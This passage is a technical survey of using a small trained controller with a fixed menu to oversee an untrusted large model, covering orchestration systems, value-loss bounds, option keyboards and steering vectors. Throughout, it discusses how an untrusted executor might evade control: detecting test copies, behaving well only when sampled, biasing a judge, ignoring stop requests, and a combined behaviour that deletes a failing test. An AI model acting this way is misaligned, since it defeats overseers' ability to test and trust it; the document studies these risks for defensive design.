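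Suppose three attempts at a task succeed, at costs of 5, 10 and 25 cents, and a fourth fails at 15 cents. With a weight of 1 on success and 0.5 on cost, the rewards are 1.5, 1.375, 1 and 0. The training algorithm, GRPO, subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives about 0.90, 0.69, 0.05 and −1.65. Training then makes the controller more likely to repeat the two cheaper successes and less likely to repeat the failure, while barely changing how likely it is to repeat the 25-cent success.

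The training data combined a public set of reasoning questions with about 4,000 synthetic tasks in ten domains, such as travel and medicine. Su and colleagues also varied the available tools and their prices so that the controller could not memorise which model to call.

The three tests were Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions in many subjects), FRAMES (questions that need facts from several Wikipedia articles) and τ²-Bench (customer-service tasks). The scores are percentages from November 2025, and OpenAI has since released stronger models than GPT-5. Costs are averages over the first two tests.

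| Model in charge | Tools | Humanity's Last Exam | FRAMES | τ²-Bench | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | basic | 4.7 | 26.5 | 40.7 | 1.3 cents |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | basic and other models | 30.6 | 68.9 | 72.3 | 27.6 cents |
| Orchestrator | basic and other models | 37.1 | 76.3 | 80.2 | 9.2 cents |
| GPT-5 | basic | 35.1 | 74.0 | 77.7 | 30.2 cents |
| GPT-5 | basic and other models | 21.2 | 57.5 | 62.3 | 17.8 cents |

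Orchestrator called GPT-5 in about 40% of its steps on τ²-Bench and still scored higher than GPT-5 working alone. This lead is somewhat uncertain because Su and colleagues could not reproduce the 84.2% that OpenAI had reported for GPT-5 on the benchmark.

Access to stronger models raised the untrained Qwen3-8B's score on Humanity's Last Exam from 4.7% to 30.6%. Training added another 6.5 points and cut the cost by two-thirds. Most of the improvement in score therefore came from the larger models. Being better at answering questions evidently does not make a model better at delegating them. GPT-5, a far stronger model, did worse as a controller than the untrained Qwen3-8B because it kept passing work to the smaller GPT-5-mini.

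Orchestrator also worked with models it had never used in training. With a new set of tools, it scored 22.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 17.8% for Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the other controllers.

### Giving credit to single decisions

GRPO as used in ToolOrchestra gives every decision in an attempt the same credit. If a successful attempt contains nine sensible calls and a pointless one, training reinforces all ten. Several projects from 2026 instead try alternative decisions at the same point in an attempt and compare what follows each one.

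Guo, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *SciOrch*, trained an 8-billion-parameter controller to split science questions that include figures into parts and send the parts to 16 commercial models. For each training question, they built a tree of attempts with up to 64 endings. Each choice's score is its average success rate minus the average across all choices at that point. If one choice leads to success in three of four attempts and the only other choice in one of four, their scores are +0.25 and −0.25.

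The comparison is informative only when the alternatives really differ. After one round of training, the full method reached 45.2%. Without the step that selects dissimilar alternatives, it reached 37.5%, below the untrained controller's 40.0%.

*COLLATOR* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) narrows the comparison further. Its controller writes a complete plan that gives each agent a duty, a level of computing power and a list of the other agents whose output it receives. The researchers change one entry, run the original and changed plans, and apply the difference in reward only to the words that specify that entry.

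The controller in *E3-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) makes decisions in larger units. It sets a milestone, which is a checkable intermediate goal, plans the steps towards it and then sets the next one. Without milestones, the controller planned the whole task at once, and average scores fell by 6.0 points in mathematics, 5.8 in simulated household and shopping tasks, and 3.9 in research questions, where the full system had scored only 14.2. This supports decisions of intermediate length, but credit assignment may not fully explain the drop, because removing the milestones also stopped the controller from replanning midway.

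The billing company could use the same approach on a copy of its system. It would restore the same untested draft several times, run the tests in some copies and redraft in others, and compare the results. But an executor that detected it was running in a copy could make a dangerous choice look good.

### How small the controller can be

No study has established a minimum size for the controller, and the results differ. In preliminary trials, Guo and colleagues found that a controller with 4 billion parameters failed to produce valid decompositions, so they used one with 8 billion. Liu and colleagues got a 3-billion-parameter controller to work, although it did worse than one with 7 billion on every test.

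| Test | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 85.4% | 90.4% |
| Simulated household tasks (ALFWorld) | 66.7% | 70.2% |
| Simulated online shopping (WebShop) | 58.0% | 62.7% |
| Research with tools (GAIA) | 15.2% | 20.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5.1% | 7.8% |

The executors in these tests had 7 billion parameters, so they were close or equal in size to the controller. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues replaced the executors with GPT-5-mini without retraining the 7-billion-parameter controller. The system scored 45.7% on GAIA, compared with 29.1% for GPT-5-mini using tools alone. A controller trained with one executor can thus direct a stronger one, at least when both are cooperative.

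How large the controller must be probably depends on what it has to write. In SciOrch, the controller reads scientific figures, formulates sub-questions and puts them in a strict format. In E3-ORCH, it writes plans whose steps must refer to one another correctly, and even the 7-billion-parameter model needed a specific reward for this. With the reward, 95.4% of its plans could run, compared with 60.4% without it. The billing controller only has to name one of four behaviours, so it could be smaller, though it must still understand the situation well enough to choose the right one.

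SciOrch also indicates how much a weak controller can achieve. The base model alone answered 27.5% of the test questions correctly. After training as a controller, it averaged 55.2% over five runs, compared with 52.9% for Gemini-3-Pro, the strongest single model. That lead is about five questions out of 240.

### A controller that supplies no content

*MetaCtrl* (September 2026) comes closest to a controller that only picks from a menu. It has 4 billion parameters and regulates a frozen reasoning model, which pauses at the ends of paragraphs. The controller sees the problem and the latest piece of reasoning, and picks one of four actions:

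- "continue" adds nothing;
- "fast think" asks for only the essential derivation;
- "skip think" asks the model to go to the answer with as little further reasoning as possible;
- "stop think" asks it to state its conclusion and finish.

The last three actions add a fixed sentence to the model's context. The controller never suggests a method or corrects a mistake, so it doesn't need to be able to solve the problem.

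Training used 7,500 mathematics problems with known answers. The controller received −1 for a wrong answer and, for a correct one, 1 plus a bonus of up to 0.5 depending on how short the reasoning was compared with other correct attempts at the same problem. With the 7-billion-parameter reasoner used in training, the controller raised average accuracy on four tests from 53.3% to 59.0% and shortened the output by 47%. It also shortened the output of the 32-billion-parameter reasoner mentioned earlier by 46%, but that reasoner scored slightly higher without the controller, at 62.3%.

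The trained controller mostly lets the reasoner continue without intervening. On the hardest problems in one test, it chose "continue" 0.6% of the time before training and 77.2% afterwards. Larger general models intervened too much. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (552 billion parameters) as the controller, the system averaged 55.2% across five tests, compared with 58.0% with no controller and 62.8% with the small trained one. The large models had not been trained for this job, so the comparison mainly supports training the controller rather than keeping it small.

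The design is attractive for an untrusted executor because a controller limited to four fixed messages can't add bad ideas of its own. But the messages are only requests, so an uncooperative model could keep reasoning after receiving "Stop think". The controller also reads the model's free text, which could mislead it.

Developers also need to choose the reward carefully. Doubling the bonus for short reasoning lowered accuracy on a set of 30 competition problems to 30.7%, compared with 50.0% with no controller. A company that rewarded speed too heavily could likewise train its controller to publish code before it was ready.

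### Planning everything in advance

A controller could also avoid reading the executor's output by fixing the whole plan beforehand. For the billing software, the plan might be to draft a change, run the tests, publish if they pass, and otherwise redraft up to three times before calling a person. People could inspect the plan before the executor starts, and nothing the executor wrote could change it.

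*AgentOrch* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this reduces accuracy. Its benchmark, from October 2026, has 650 business procedures, each run under several conditions, for 3,220 cases in all. In one arrangement, the model writes a complete workflow, which may contain branches and loops, before it sees a case's input. The workflow then runs without the model. In the other, the model chooses one tool call at a time and sees each result. The main score averages how well the execution matches a reference and whether it makes the required changes without unwanted ones.

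For every model, choosing step by step was more accurate than using a planned workflow. The gap was 40.7 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 15.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5 for Claude Opus 5, the last two with extended reasoning. Choosing step by step also took 23.2 times as many model calls, on average across three models. Showing the model the input in advance barely changed the average score of planned workflows.

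Three changes raised the average score. Building the workflow piece by piece, with an automatic check after each addition, added 10.0 points across six models. Training on 3,000 example workflows added 12.2 points across five. Letting the model revise its workflow after trial runs added 6.2 points across eight. Most of that last gain came from repairing workflows that could not run, often because of mistakes in the details of tool calls.

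A controller that only picks named behaviours does not write those details, so planning ahead might hurt its performance less than these results suggest. But the test also makes planning look easier than it would be in the billing case, because a tool call gives a fairly predictable result and a language model drafting a change may not. Small models were also poor planners. Qwen3-4B scored 13.8% when it planned a complete workflow and 41.8% when it worked step by step. Training raised the planning score only to 27.2%, so a person would probably have to write the plan for a small controller.

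### Whether the controller's training can be trusted

When the executor is untrusted, the most important difference between these controllers is where the reward comes from. None of them learned with an executor that was working against them.

| System | Controller writes | Reward depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues | a choice of tool and a request | verdicts from GPT-5 or program checks, plus cost, time and preferences |
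| Liu and colleagues, E3-ORCH | milestones and plans | a mathematics checker or a separate grading model, plus cost and valid plans |
| Guo and colleagues | a choice of model and a sub-question | agreement with a known answer |
| *MetaCtrl* | one of four actions | agreement with a known answer, plus length |

In ToolOrchestra, GPT-5 is both a tool and a judge, so an untrusted model could shape the controller's preferences. Suppose GPT-5 answers some type of question correctly 60% of the time, and another tool does so 65% of the time. If GPT-5 as judge also passes a quarter of its own wrong answers, its apparent success rate is 70%, and the controller learns to prefer the worse tool. There is no evidence that this happened, and the judge had a fairly narrow job, comparing answers such as names and dates.

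The controller's information about its tools has a similar weakness. Su and colleagues ran each model on ten sample tasks and had another language model write a description from the results. Ten tasks may be enough to find out that a model is weak at chemistry, but they are too few to rule out rare misconduct, because ten clean runs are compatible with a true rate of up to 26% at 95% confidence. A model that deliberately did well in the sample would also get a better description than it deserved. E3-ORCH assumes that the descriptions of its executors are accurate and stable, but acknowledges that this may not hold in practice.

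A weak controller may also rely too much on a strong model. When Su and colleagues told the untrained Qwen3-8B to get the best results at the lowest cost, it sent 73% of cases to GPT-5. Some reliance is sensible when the other model is more capable, but much of this was unnecessary. Across the three main tests, Orchestrator, the trained version, scored higher than the untrained model while calling GPT-5 1.6 times per task instead of 6.0. However, training penalised only expense, so a controller with this reward has no reason to avoid a cheap model that is dangerous.

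A controller can delegate well without checking the results. Guo and colleagues warn that their controller does not verify the facts it receives, so it can combine wrong answers into a coherent and convincing whole. In the billing case, the equivalent would be publishing because the executor's summary recommends it.

A controller meant to be trusted would need a reward that the executor cannot influence. This is straightforward when a program can compare the result with a known answer. In some of ToolOrchestra's synthetic tasks, the program compares the whole final database with the correct one, which can also catch unwanted changes. Real billing complaints come without a correct final database, so the company would need to have people inspect a sample of releases or rely on weak supervision of a strong model.

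The company would also need to base its descriptions of behaviours on its own tests, and to train the controller with executors that sometimes misbehave by design. If summaries are always reliable in training, the controller will learn to treat them as reliable. After training, the company would need to examine the controller again, because reinforcement learning may have taught even a small model to exploit the reward.

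Finally, the controller needs a reward for stopping. In ToolOrchestra, an attempt that gives up earns 0, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing is never worse than giving up. The billing company could add "call a person" to the menu with a value of, say, 0.3. Publishing a passing draft would then be better than calling a person only if the chance of a broken release was below about 3.3%.

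## What is lost when a model may act only through a fixed menu

A perfectly trained controller can still do no better than the best policy its menu allows. If the billing company's four behaviours leave out something that a job needs, more training will not supply it. Value loss measures this shortfall. It is the gap in expected return between the best unrestricted policy and the best policy the menu allows:

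L = maxₛ [ V*(s) − V_menu(s) ]

V*(s) is the value of state s when the system may do anything, and V_menu(s) is its value when the controller makes the best possible choices from the menu. The maximum difference between them over all states is a cautious measure of what is lost, because a menu that loses almost nothing from the usual starting point may still lose a great deal from a state that seldom comes up.

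### Why options complicate the definition

A state and a policy are enough to determine the expected return with single actions, but may not be with options. Abel points out that the same state can occur while one option is running, while another is running, or just after one has ended. In the billing case, the code might be the same while the executor is reading it, while the executor is redrafting it, and when the controller is about to choose. Each situation has its own expected return, so V_menu(s) has no single value.

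Abel's solution is to restrict the options. A function φ sorts the states into blocks, such as the rooms of a building. An option is "φ-relative" if it may start anywhere in one block and ends as soon as the system leaves that block. A policy that assigns one such option to each block specifies behaviour in every state, so its value can be compared with V*. A later paper on near-optimal hierarchies, *Realizable Abstractions* (2025), uses the same kind of option but also lets the choice depend on the previous block.

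The billing menu nearly fits. Its blocks could be "no untested draft", "untested draft" and "passing draft", and drafting, testing and publishing would each end when the system leaves one of them. But "read and summarise" does not fit, because it can start anywhere and does not change the block. The step limits do not fit either, because they can end a behaviour before the system leaves its block. A company that wants to keep those limits can measure the loss only in states where the controller is about to choose, since V_menu has a definite value there.

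### A goal that the menu cannot reach

A corridor has five cells, numbered 0 to 4. A robot starts in cell 0 and can step left, step right or halt. Halting in cell 2 earns a reward of 1 and ends the task, and nothing else earns a reward. The discount factor γ is 0.95. A robot that can choose freely among these actions steps right twice and halts, which gives a return of 0.95², or about 0.90.

If the controller's menu has only two options, "walk to the right end" and "walk to the left end", it can only send the robot back and forth. Both options cross cell 2 but neither ends there, so the return is 0 and the value loss is the full 0.90.

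Adding "halt" to the menu would not help, because the controller can choose only when the robot is at one end of the corridor. *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Jing, 2026) distinguishes the loss caused by having to let each option finish from the loss in the policy learned under that rule. With "halt" on the menu, the corridor's loss comes entirely from having to let each walk finish, and a controller that could interrupt a walk would avoid it.

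The billing company could run into the same problem. Halfway through a draft, the executor comes across a customer contract that sets its own invoice dates, and it should stop and ask someone. "Call a person" may be on the menu, but the controller cannot pick it until drafting ends.

More experience does not reduce this kind of loss. *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (2026) uses a result by Fruit and Lazaric from 2017 about regret, the reward that a learning agent misses compared with the best unrestricted policy. Over T steps,

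regret = regret from learning to use the options + T × (gap in average reward per step)

A good learner makes fewer mistakes over time, so the first term grows more and more slowly, while the second keeps growing at the same rate. A gap of 0.001 per step adds up to a loss of 100 over 100,000 steps, however well the controller has learned to use its menu.

One certain remedy is to add every single-step action to the menu. Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, notes that Sutton and colleagues' learning method then converges to the optimal policy, although the extra choices may slow learning. But this also removes the restriction, so the controller can make the system do anything it is capable of, including by mistake, and a small model again has to choose between individual edits.

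The restriction can also prevent harm in the corridor. Suppose halting in cell 2 gives a reward of −20 instead of 1. If the two walks are the only options, no choice the controller makes can cause a halt there, provided the executor walks as told. The best policy the menu allows determines how much value is lost, and the worst determines how much harm is possible, so a company may reasonably accept some loss to rule out a disaster.

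The loss also depends on where the options end. Jothimurugan, Bastani and Alur (2021), in *Abstract Value Iteration for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated robot to cross mazes of 9 and 16 rooms using options that each led from one region to another. The robot earned the highest discounted reward when the regions were doorways. When they were squares of the same size at the centres of the rooms, it learned quickly but settled on a worse route, probably because it could not cut diagonally across a room. It did badly when the regions were whole rooms, probably because an option that can start anywhere in a large region works much better from some places than from others.

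A doorway is a good place for an option to end because the robot has to pass through it anyway. Work on the billing software has similar points, since any sound release needs a draft that compiles and a test run. Returning control at these points sacrifices little and lets the controller stop the work before it goes further.

### When each behaviour is good but the whole is poor

Dietterich distinguishes two meanings of "optimal" in a hierarchy. A policy is hierarchically optimal if it achieves the highest total reward of all policies that fit the hierarchy. It is recursively optimal if each behaviour is the best for its own subtask, given the behaviours it can call. A recursively optimal policy may achieve less reward overall, because a behaviour can finish its own task in a way that makes the next one harder.

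His example is a robot in a room with two doors, trying to reach a goal in the next room. The robot can leave by the upper door in three moves or by the lower door in two. The goal is then two more moves away if it used the upper door and six more if it used the lower. A behaviour trained only to leave the room quickly takes the lower door, so the robot reaches the goal in eight moves instead of the five it would have needed through the upper door.

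A controller that learns to use a fixed set of options cannot correct flaws in how those options were trained. If "leave the room" always means the nearest door, the controller cannot choose the other one. Similarly, an executor trained to produce code that compiles may produce code that is very hard to test.

Scoring the endings as well as the moves fixes the problem in the room. If leaving by the upper door scores −2 and leaving by the lower door scores −6, the best way to leave the room is also the best way to reach the goal. In practice, a programmer usually has to guess these scores. Dietterich used a simple rule that gave good endings 0 and bad endings a fixed penalty such as −100. He also warns against defining endings carelessly. If the task in the second room counts going back through a door as finishing, the robot may walk between the rooms forever.

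Recursive optimality has an advantage when the executor is untrusted, because the executor can solve each subtask without knowing its purpose in the wider job. Scoring the states in which a subtask can end reduces the loss, but it also reveals which of those states the controller's side prefers. An executor with aims of its own might be able to use that information.

### A bound on the loss

It is possible to limit the value loss without finding the best policy. Suppose that wherever the controller has to choose, the menu contains a good option. "Good" means that running the option and then playing optimally, free of the menu, would earn within ε of V*. Suppose also that each of these options lasts at least d steps. Then

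L ≤ ε / (1 − γᵈ)

The proof has three steps, taking L as the largest loss of a controller that always picks a good option:

1. The controller picks a good option in state s. If optimal play followed, the shortfall would be at most ε.
2. Optimal play does not follow, because the controller has to use the menu again. From its next decision onward, it falls short by at most L.
3. That decision comes at least d steps later, so this further shortfall is worth at most γᵈL now.

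Together these give L ≤ ε + γᵈL, which rearranges to the bound. The best policy on the menu loses no more than this. Abel proves the case d = 1 for φ-relative options by adding up the shortfalls across decisions. Accounting for how long the options last gives the more general form. With ε = 0.02 and γ = 0.99, the bound falls quickly as the options get longer.

| Minimum length d | Bound on the loss |
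|---|---|
| 1 step | 2.0 |
| 5 steps | 0.41 |
| 10 steps | 0.21 |
| 50 steps | 0.05 |

If returns can range only from 0 to 1, a bound of 2.0 on the loss is uninformative, while a bound of 0.05 is a useful guarantee. The bound is even simpler for a job that ends after a few decisions, because each decision reduces the return by at most ε. With ε = 0.02, a billing job with three decisions loses at most 0.06.

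A small ε can be misleading, as in the corridor. Walking from cell 0 to the right end takes four steps. Optimal play would then take two steps back and halt, for a return of 0.95⁶, or about 0.74. The walk therefore looks only 0.17 worse than the best return of 0.90. But the bound is 0.167 / (1 − 0.95⁴), or 0.90, which is exactly the loss that occurs. The gap looks small because the test scores each walk as if optimal play followed, which this menu never permits.

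The table may also suggest that a company should simply make its options longer. But ε covers everything that goes wrong while an option runs, so it usually grows with d. If an option gives up a small amount δ at every step, its total shortfall is

ε = δ(1 − γᵈ) / (1 − γ)

Putting this into the bound gives δ/(1 − γ), regardless of the option's length. With δ = 0.02, a 50-step option has an ε of 0.79, and the bound is again 2.0. Long options therefore help only if the total loss over the whole option stays small.

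It is hard for a small menu to cover every long sequence of actions. With four actions, four one-step options cover every possibility, but there are about 10³⁰ fixed sequences of 50 actions. A behaviour that reacts to what happens can replace a vast number of these sequences, so a capable executor helps. The behaviour must still work from every state in which the controller might need it, and cope with whatever comes up over 50 steps.

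Abel also proves a converse. If the loss is at most η, then in every state of every block, some option is within η of optimal, provided that optimal play follows it. So if even one stage of the work lacks a good option, the guarantee fails for the whole menu.

The bound also assumes that ε stays fixed, so it no longer holds if the executor does worse work in production than in tests.

### What the published bounds require

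Several other bounds start from differences in what the options do rather than in their value. One of Abel's bounds compares an available option with the best behaviour in the same block, using the expected reward and the discounted forecast of end states for each. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) tightens that result. *Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Gu and colleagues, 2018) studies a controller that sets a new goal every c steps, with a lower-level policy turning each goal into actions.

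In the table, N is the number of states, M the number of regions in which options start and end, and R the largest reward per step. The permitted differences are ε, ε_R and ε_T.

| Source | What has to be close | Bound on the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Abel, values | the value of some option and of the best behaviour in its block | ε / (1 − γ) |
| Abel, models | their rewards (ε_R) and forecasts for each end state (ε_T) | (ε_R + N·ε_T·R) / (1 − γ)² |
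| Lobel and Parr | the same rewards and forecasts | R/(1 − γ) − (R − ε_R) / (1 − γ + (N − 1)ε_T) |
| Jothimurugan and colleagues | an option's rewards and forecasts from different starting points in a region | ((1 − γ)ε_R + M·ε_T) / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ − M·ε_T)) |
| Nachum and colleagues | the states that follow any possible behaviour and those that follow some goal | 2γRε / ((1 − γ)(1 − γᶜ)) |

Suppose there are 1,000 states, the discount factor γ is 0.99, the maximum reward per step R is 1, rewards are identical, and the forecast probabilities of each end state differ by at most 0.00001. Returns can range from 0 to 100. Abel's bound on the loss is 100, the largest loss possible, and Lobel and Parr's is about 50. The older kind of proof adds an error at every step, so the total error in probability can exceed 1. Lobel and Parr instead track how much two distributions still overlap, which shrinks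 at each step but cannot fall below zero. They also construct a case that reaches their bound exactly, so improving the bound would require extra assumptions.

Even the tighter bound is of little use for a language model, because the model's state includes the transcript, which makes N enormous. Abel's bound on values does not contain N, but estimating ε requires some idea of how much reward optimal play would bring, and nobody knows that for billing software. The company could compare the results from its menu with those of skilled programmers working freely, which would reveal some losses but would not establish an upper limit on them.

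Jothimurugan and colleagues give a bound that depends on the number of regions, which can be small, instead of the number of states. With four regions, γ = 0.99, equal rewards and forecasts accurate to within 0.00001, the loss is at most about 0.40, in a task where the highest possible return is 1. Comparing the result with the best unrestricted policy also requires assuming that actions have predictable effects, that the only reward is for reaching the goal, and that every route to the goal can be divided into permitted trips between regions. Without the last assumption, the bound covers only the loss relative to the best use of the given options, not the loss from being restricted to them.

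Nachum and colleagues' bound on the loss shrinks as the gap between choices grows. With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, the loss is at most 19,800ε when the controller chooses at every step and at most about 500ε when it chooses every 50 steps. However, their condition is much more demanding than Abel's. For every behaviour that the lower level could carry out over c steps, some goal must produce nearly the same states. This suits a system meant to learn any task that might come along, but it defeats containment, because the goals must also reproduce the harmful behaviours. Abel's conditions on values and models require only one good option in each block, so a menu can satisfy them and still leave out the harmful ones.

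### How much the controller decides

A menu also limits how much information the controller's choices can carry. Each choice among eight options carries at most three bits, so 100 choices carry at most 300 bits. If those options run for 5,000 steps in total, a system free to choose among 100,000 tokens at each step could convey up to 5,000 × log₂ 100,000, or roughly 83,000 bits. The controller's 300 bits are about 0.4% of that.

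Both figures are upper limits. Most tokens would make no sense at any given point, so real text carries much less than the maximum. A controller that usually makes the same choice also falls below its limit. On the hardest problems in one test, for example, MetaCtrl's controller chose "continue" so often that its choices carried at most about 1.1 bits each, compared with two bits for four equally likely actions.

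A small menu limits the harm a manipulated or badly trained controller can do, because the controller can do only what some sequence of menu choices allows. Experiments with small signals suggest that a few bits can draw out much of a model's ability, so the limit need not make the system useless.

Even 300 bits allow 2³⁰⁰ sequences of choices, about 10⁹⁰, which is too many to test. More importantly, the limit applies only to the controller. The executor still chooses every token and has all 83,000 bits available to it. Choosing "Draft a change" from a four-item menu takes two bits, but the draft may contain thousands of lines.

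The limit also disappears when the menu is continuous, which gives the controller much finer control over the large model. Kobayashi and colleagues' controller picks a code of eight numbers. If each number is stored with 16 bits, one choice can carry 128 bits, and 100 choices can carry 12,800.

### Making new options by combining old ones

Adding more options can reduce value loss, but it makes learning harder. Abel tested four learning algorithms in a simple world of four rooms, with between 100 and 1,000,000 steps of experience. With one good option per room, all four found near-optimal policies almost immediately. With more good options per room, they found worse policies for the same amount of experience, although the gap tended to close as experience grew. Learning with randomly chosen options failed even after a million steps.

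The number of options can also grow very quickly. *The Option Keyboard* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent managing several nutrients. At any moment it may seek, avoid or ignore each one. Covering every combination takes 3ᵐ options for m nutrients, which is nine for two nutrients and 6,561 for eight. The paper's solution is to train a few behaviours and combine them as needed, as a pianist combines keys into chords.

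Each basic behaviour comes with a cumulant, a signal that plays the part of a reward for that behaviour. In training, the system learns the value of every basic behaviour under every cumulant. With d behaviours, this means d² value functions. The controller then picks a weight wᵢ for each cumulant eᵢ, and the keyboard does the rest:

1. It forms the combined signal e = Σᵢ wᵢeᵢ.
2. For each basic behaviour j, it finds the value of each action a under the new signal by adding the stored values, Qⱼ(a) = Σᵢ wᵢQᵢⱼ(a).
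3. It takes the action with the highest value under any of the basic behaviours, and repeats this until the best action is to stop.

None of these steps involves further training. If the stored values are accurate, the combined behaviour scores at least as well on the combined signal as any basic behaviour. Weights can also be negative, so a positive weight on walking and a negative one on grasping would produce a robot that walks and avoids picking things up.

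Barreto and colleagues tested a simulated four-legged robot that had to reach a moving target. It learned to walk in three directions, 120 degrees apart. A controller that could combine these behaviours performed much better than one restricted to the original three. When the controller had more directions to choose from, it took longer to learn but did better in the end. The robot mostly used the basic behaviours when its intended direction was close to one of the three, and combinations when it was in between.

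Combining behaviours creates a serious problem for a company that wants to test its menu in advance, because the new behaviour may take an action that none of the basic behaviours would have taken in the same situation. Suppose the billing company trains one behaviour to finish quickly and another to leave as many tests passing as possible. The table shows made-up values for three possible first steps, assuming for simplicity that both behaviours continue in the same way afterwards.

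| First step | Speed | Passing tests | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a one-line patch that leaves a test failing | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Repair the date function properly | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Delete the failing test | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

The fast behaviour makes the patch and the careful one repairs the function, but their equally weighted combination deletes the test. The company could have run each basic behaviour 300 times without seeing a deletion, but those trials would give it no evidence about the combination. The keyboard's guarantee does not rule out the deletion, because deleting the test scores best on the combined signal.

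*Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* (Alegre, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for finding which basic behaviours a keyboard needs. The method starts with one behaviour, looks for tasks the keyboard cannot solve optimally, and trains a new behaviour for one of them. To find such tasks, it first trains the controller as well as the current keyboard allows. If some single action would still improve on the controller's choice, the keyboard cannot express that action and a behaviour is missing. In Minecart, a standard test with three reward features, two or three basic behaviours were enough for near-optimal results.

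A similar check would reveal the gap in the corridor, where halting in cell 2 is worth 1 and carrying on is worth 0. But Alegre and colleagues let their controller change the weights at every step, so it loses the advantage of making only a few decisions. Their main guarantee also covers only tasks whose reward is a weighted sum of features chosen in advance. If the company never defines "leave the tests alone" as a feature, a combination can violate it without lowering its score.

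It is also unclear whether the method would work with a large language model. The keyboard needs accurate values for each behaviour under each signal, and nobody has those for open-ended work such as programming. Adding steering vectors together is easier but less reliable, as the experiments with six directions at once showed.

A company could still use a keyboard to design its menu. It would test a short list of combinations and allow no others, as with Kobayashi and colleagues' codes. Testing eight combinations 300 times each takes 2,400 runs. If the controller can seek, avoid or ignore each of eight signals, testing every combination 300 times would take almost two million runs.

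## How much pretrained ability a small signal can call up

A choice from a menu of four carries two bits, far too little to explain how to repair a date function. The billing company's design therefore works only if the large model already has that skill and a small signal can bring it out. Several experiments, mostly on mathematics problems, have measured how small the signal can be. Some found that a very small signal was enough, but the source of the signal was different from the one in the billing case.

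### Making a steering vector

A steering vector is a direction that people add to a model's residual stream while the model runs. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, made vectors for four habits of reasoning models. One of these is backtracking, in which a model drops its current approach and tries another. The procedure was as follows:

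1. The models wrote 500 chains of reasoning, and GPT-4o labelled the passages that showed each habit.
2. At each layer, the team averaged the activations over the passages with the habit, including the token just before each passage, and subtracted the average over the whole dataset.
3. They scaled the difference to the size of the average activation at that layer, so that vectors for different habits had comparable strength.
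4. They estimated how much each layer's vector would change the model's next-token prediction, and kept the vector with the largest effect. They ignored early layers, where the vectors mostly reflect particular words.
5. While the model worked on new problems, they added the vector to get more of the habit or subtracted it to get less.

Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and the average activation is (1, 3) when the model backtracks and (1, 1) overall. The difference is (0, 2), which scales to (0, 1.4). Adding this to an activation of (0.8, 0.9) gives (0.8, 2.3), which is much closer to the backtracking average. On 50 new tasks, adding the real vectors made habits such as backtracking more common, and subtracting them made those habits less common.

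A vector works only if the model's later layers respond to it. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) computed a backtracking vector from the activations of an ordinary Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Adding it to the reasoning version of that model caused backtracking about as well as a vector computed from the reasoning version itself. Neither vector made the ordinary model backtrack, so reasoning training apparently added the response to a direction that already existed. Ward and colleagues studied only one pair of models and measured backtracking by counting words such as "wait". Still, a company that finds a promising direction in a pretrained model may not be able to use it to produce the behaviour in that model.

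### When the reasoning was there already

Reasoning training might give a model new skills, or it might teach the model when to use skills it already has. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) tested these possibilities on nine pairs of a base model and a reasoning model trained from it. They built a hybrid in which the base model writes the text and the reasoning model only sends signals.

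First, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each activation by a few active features, on sentences from the reasoning model. This sorted the sentences into 5 to 15 categories, such as "problem decomposition" and "performing calculations". Next, they ran the base model over the reasoning model's text to find where it would have chosen a different token. For each category, they trained a vector that pushed the base model towards the reasoning model's token. A small network set the strength of the push.

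On new problems, the two models run side by side. If they predict the same next token, the hybrid outputs it. If their predictions differ, the autoencoder uses the reasoning model's activations to pick the most active category, and the hybrid adds that category's vector to the base model before outputting a token.

The result is the share of the accuracy gap that the hybrid closes:

share = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning − base)

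For the largest pair trained by reinforcement learning, the base model scored 61.1% on MATH500 (competition problems), the hybrid 81.8% and the reasoning model 95.8%. The hybrid therefore closed 20.7 of the 34.7 points between the base and reasoning models, a share of about 60%. The table averages this share over MATH500, GSM8K (school word problems) and a second set of competition problems.

| Reasoning model | How it learned to reason | Share of gap closed | Tokens steered |
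|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, 0.5 billion parameters | reinforcement learning | 95% | 6% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, 1.5 billion | reinforcement learning | 81% | 6% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, 7 billion | reinforcement learning | 62% | 6% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, 32 billion | reinforcement learning | 68% | 12% |
| R1-Distill, 1.5 billion | copying a teacher | −2% | 13% |
| R1-Distill, 8 billion | copying a teacher | −3% | 15% |
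| R1-Distill, 14 billion | copying a teacher | 19% | 14% |
| R1-Distill, 32 billion | copying a teacher | 20% | 23% |
| QwQ, 32 billion | both | 20% | 24% |

The four models trained by reinforcement learning average 76%. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% for models distilled from a teacher, but the average is 11% only if QwQ is included. The four purely distilled models average 8.5%.

The three largest pairs are the fairest to compare because they share a base model and end with nearly the same accuracy. Steering with the vectors from reinforcement learning raised the base model's accuracy on MATH500 from 61% to 82%, but either of the other two sets raised it only to 66%.

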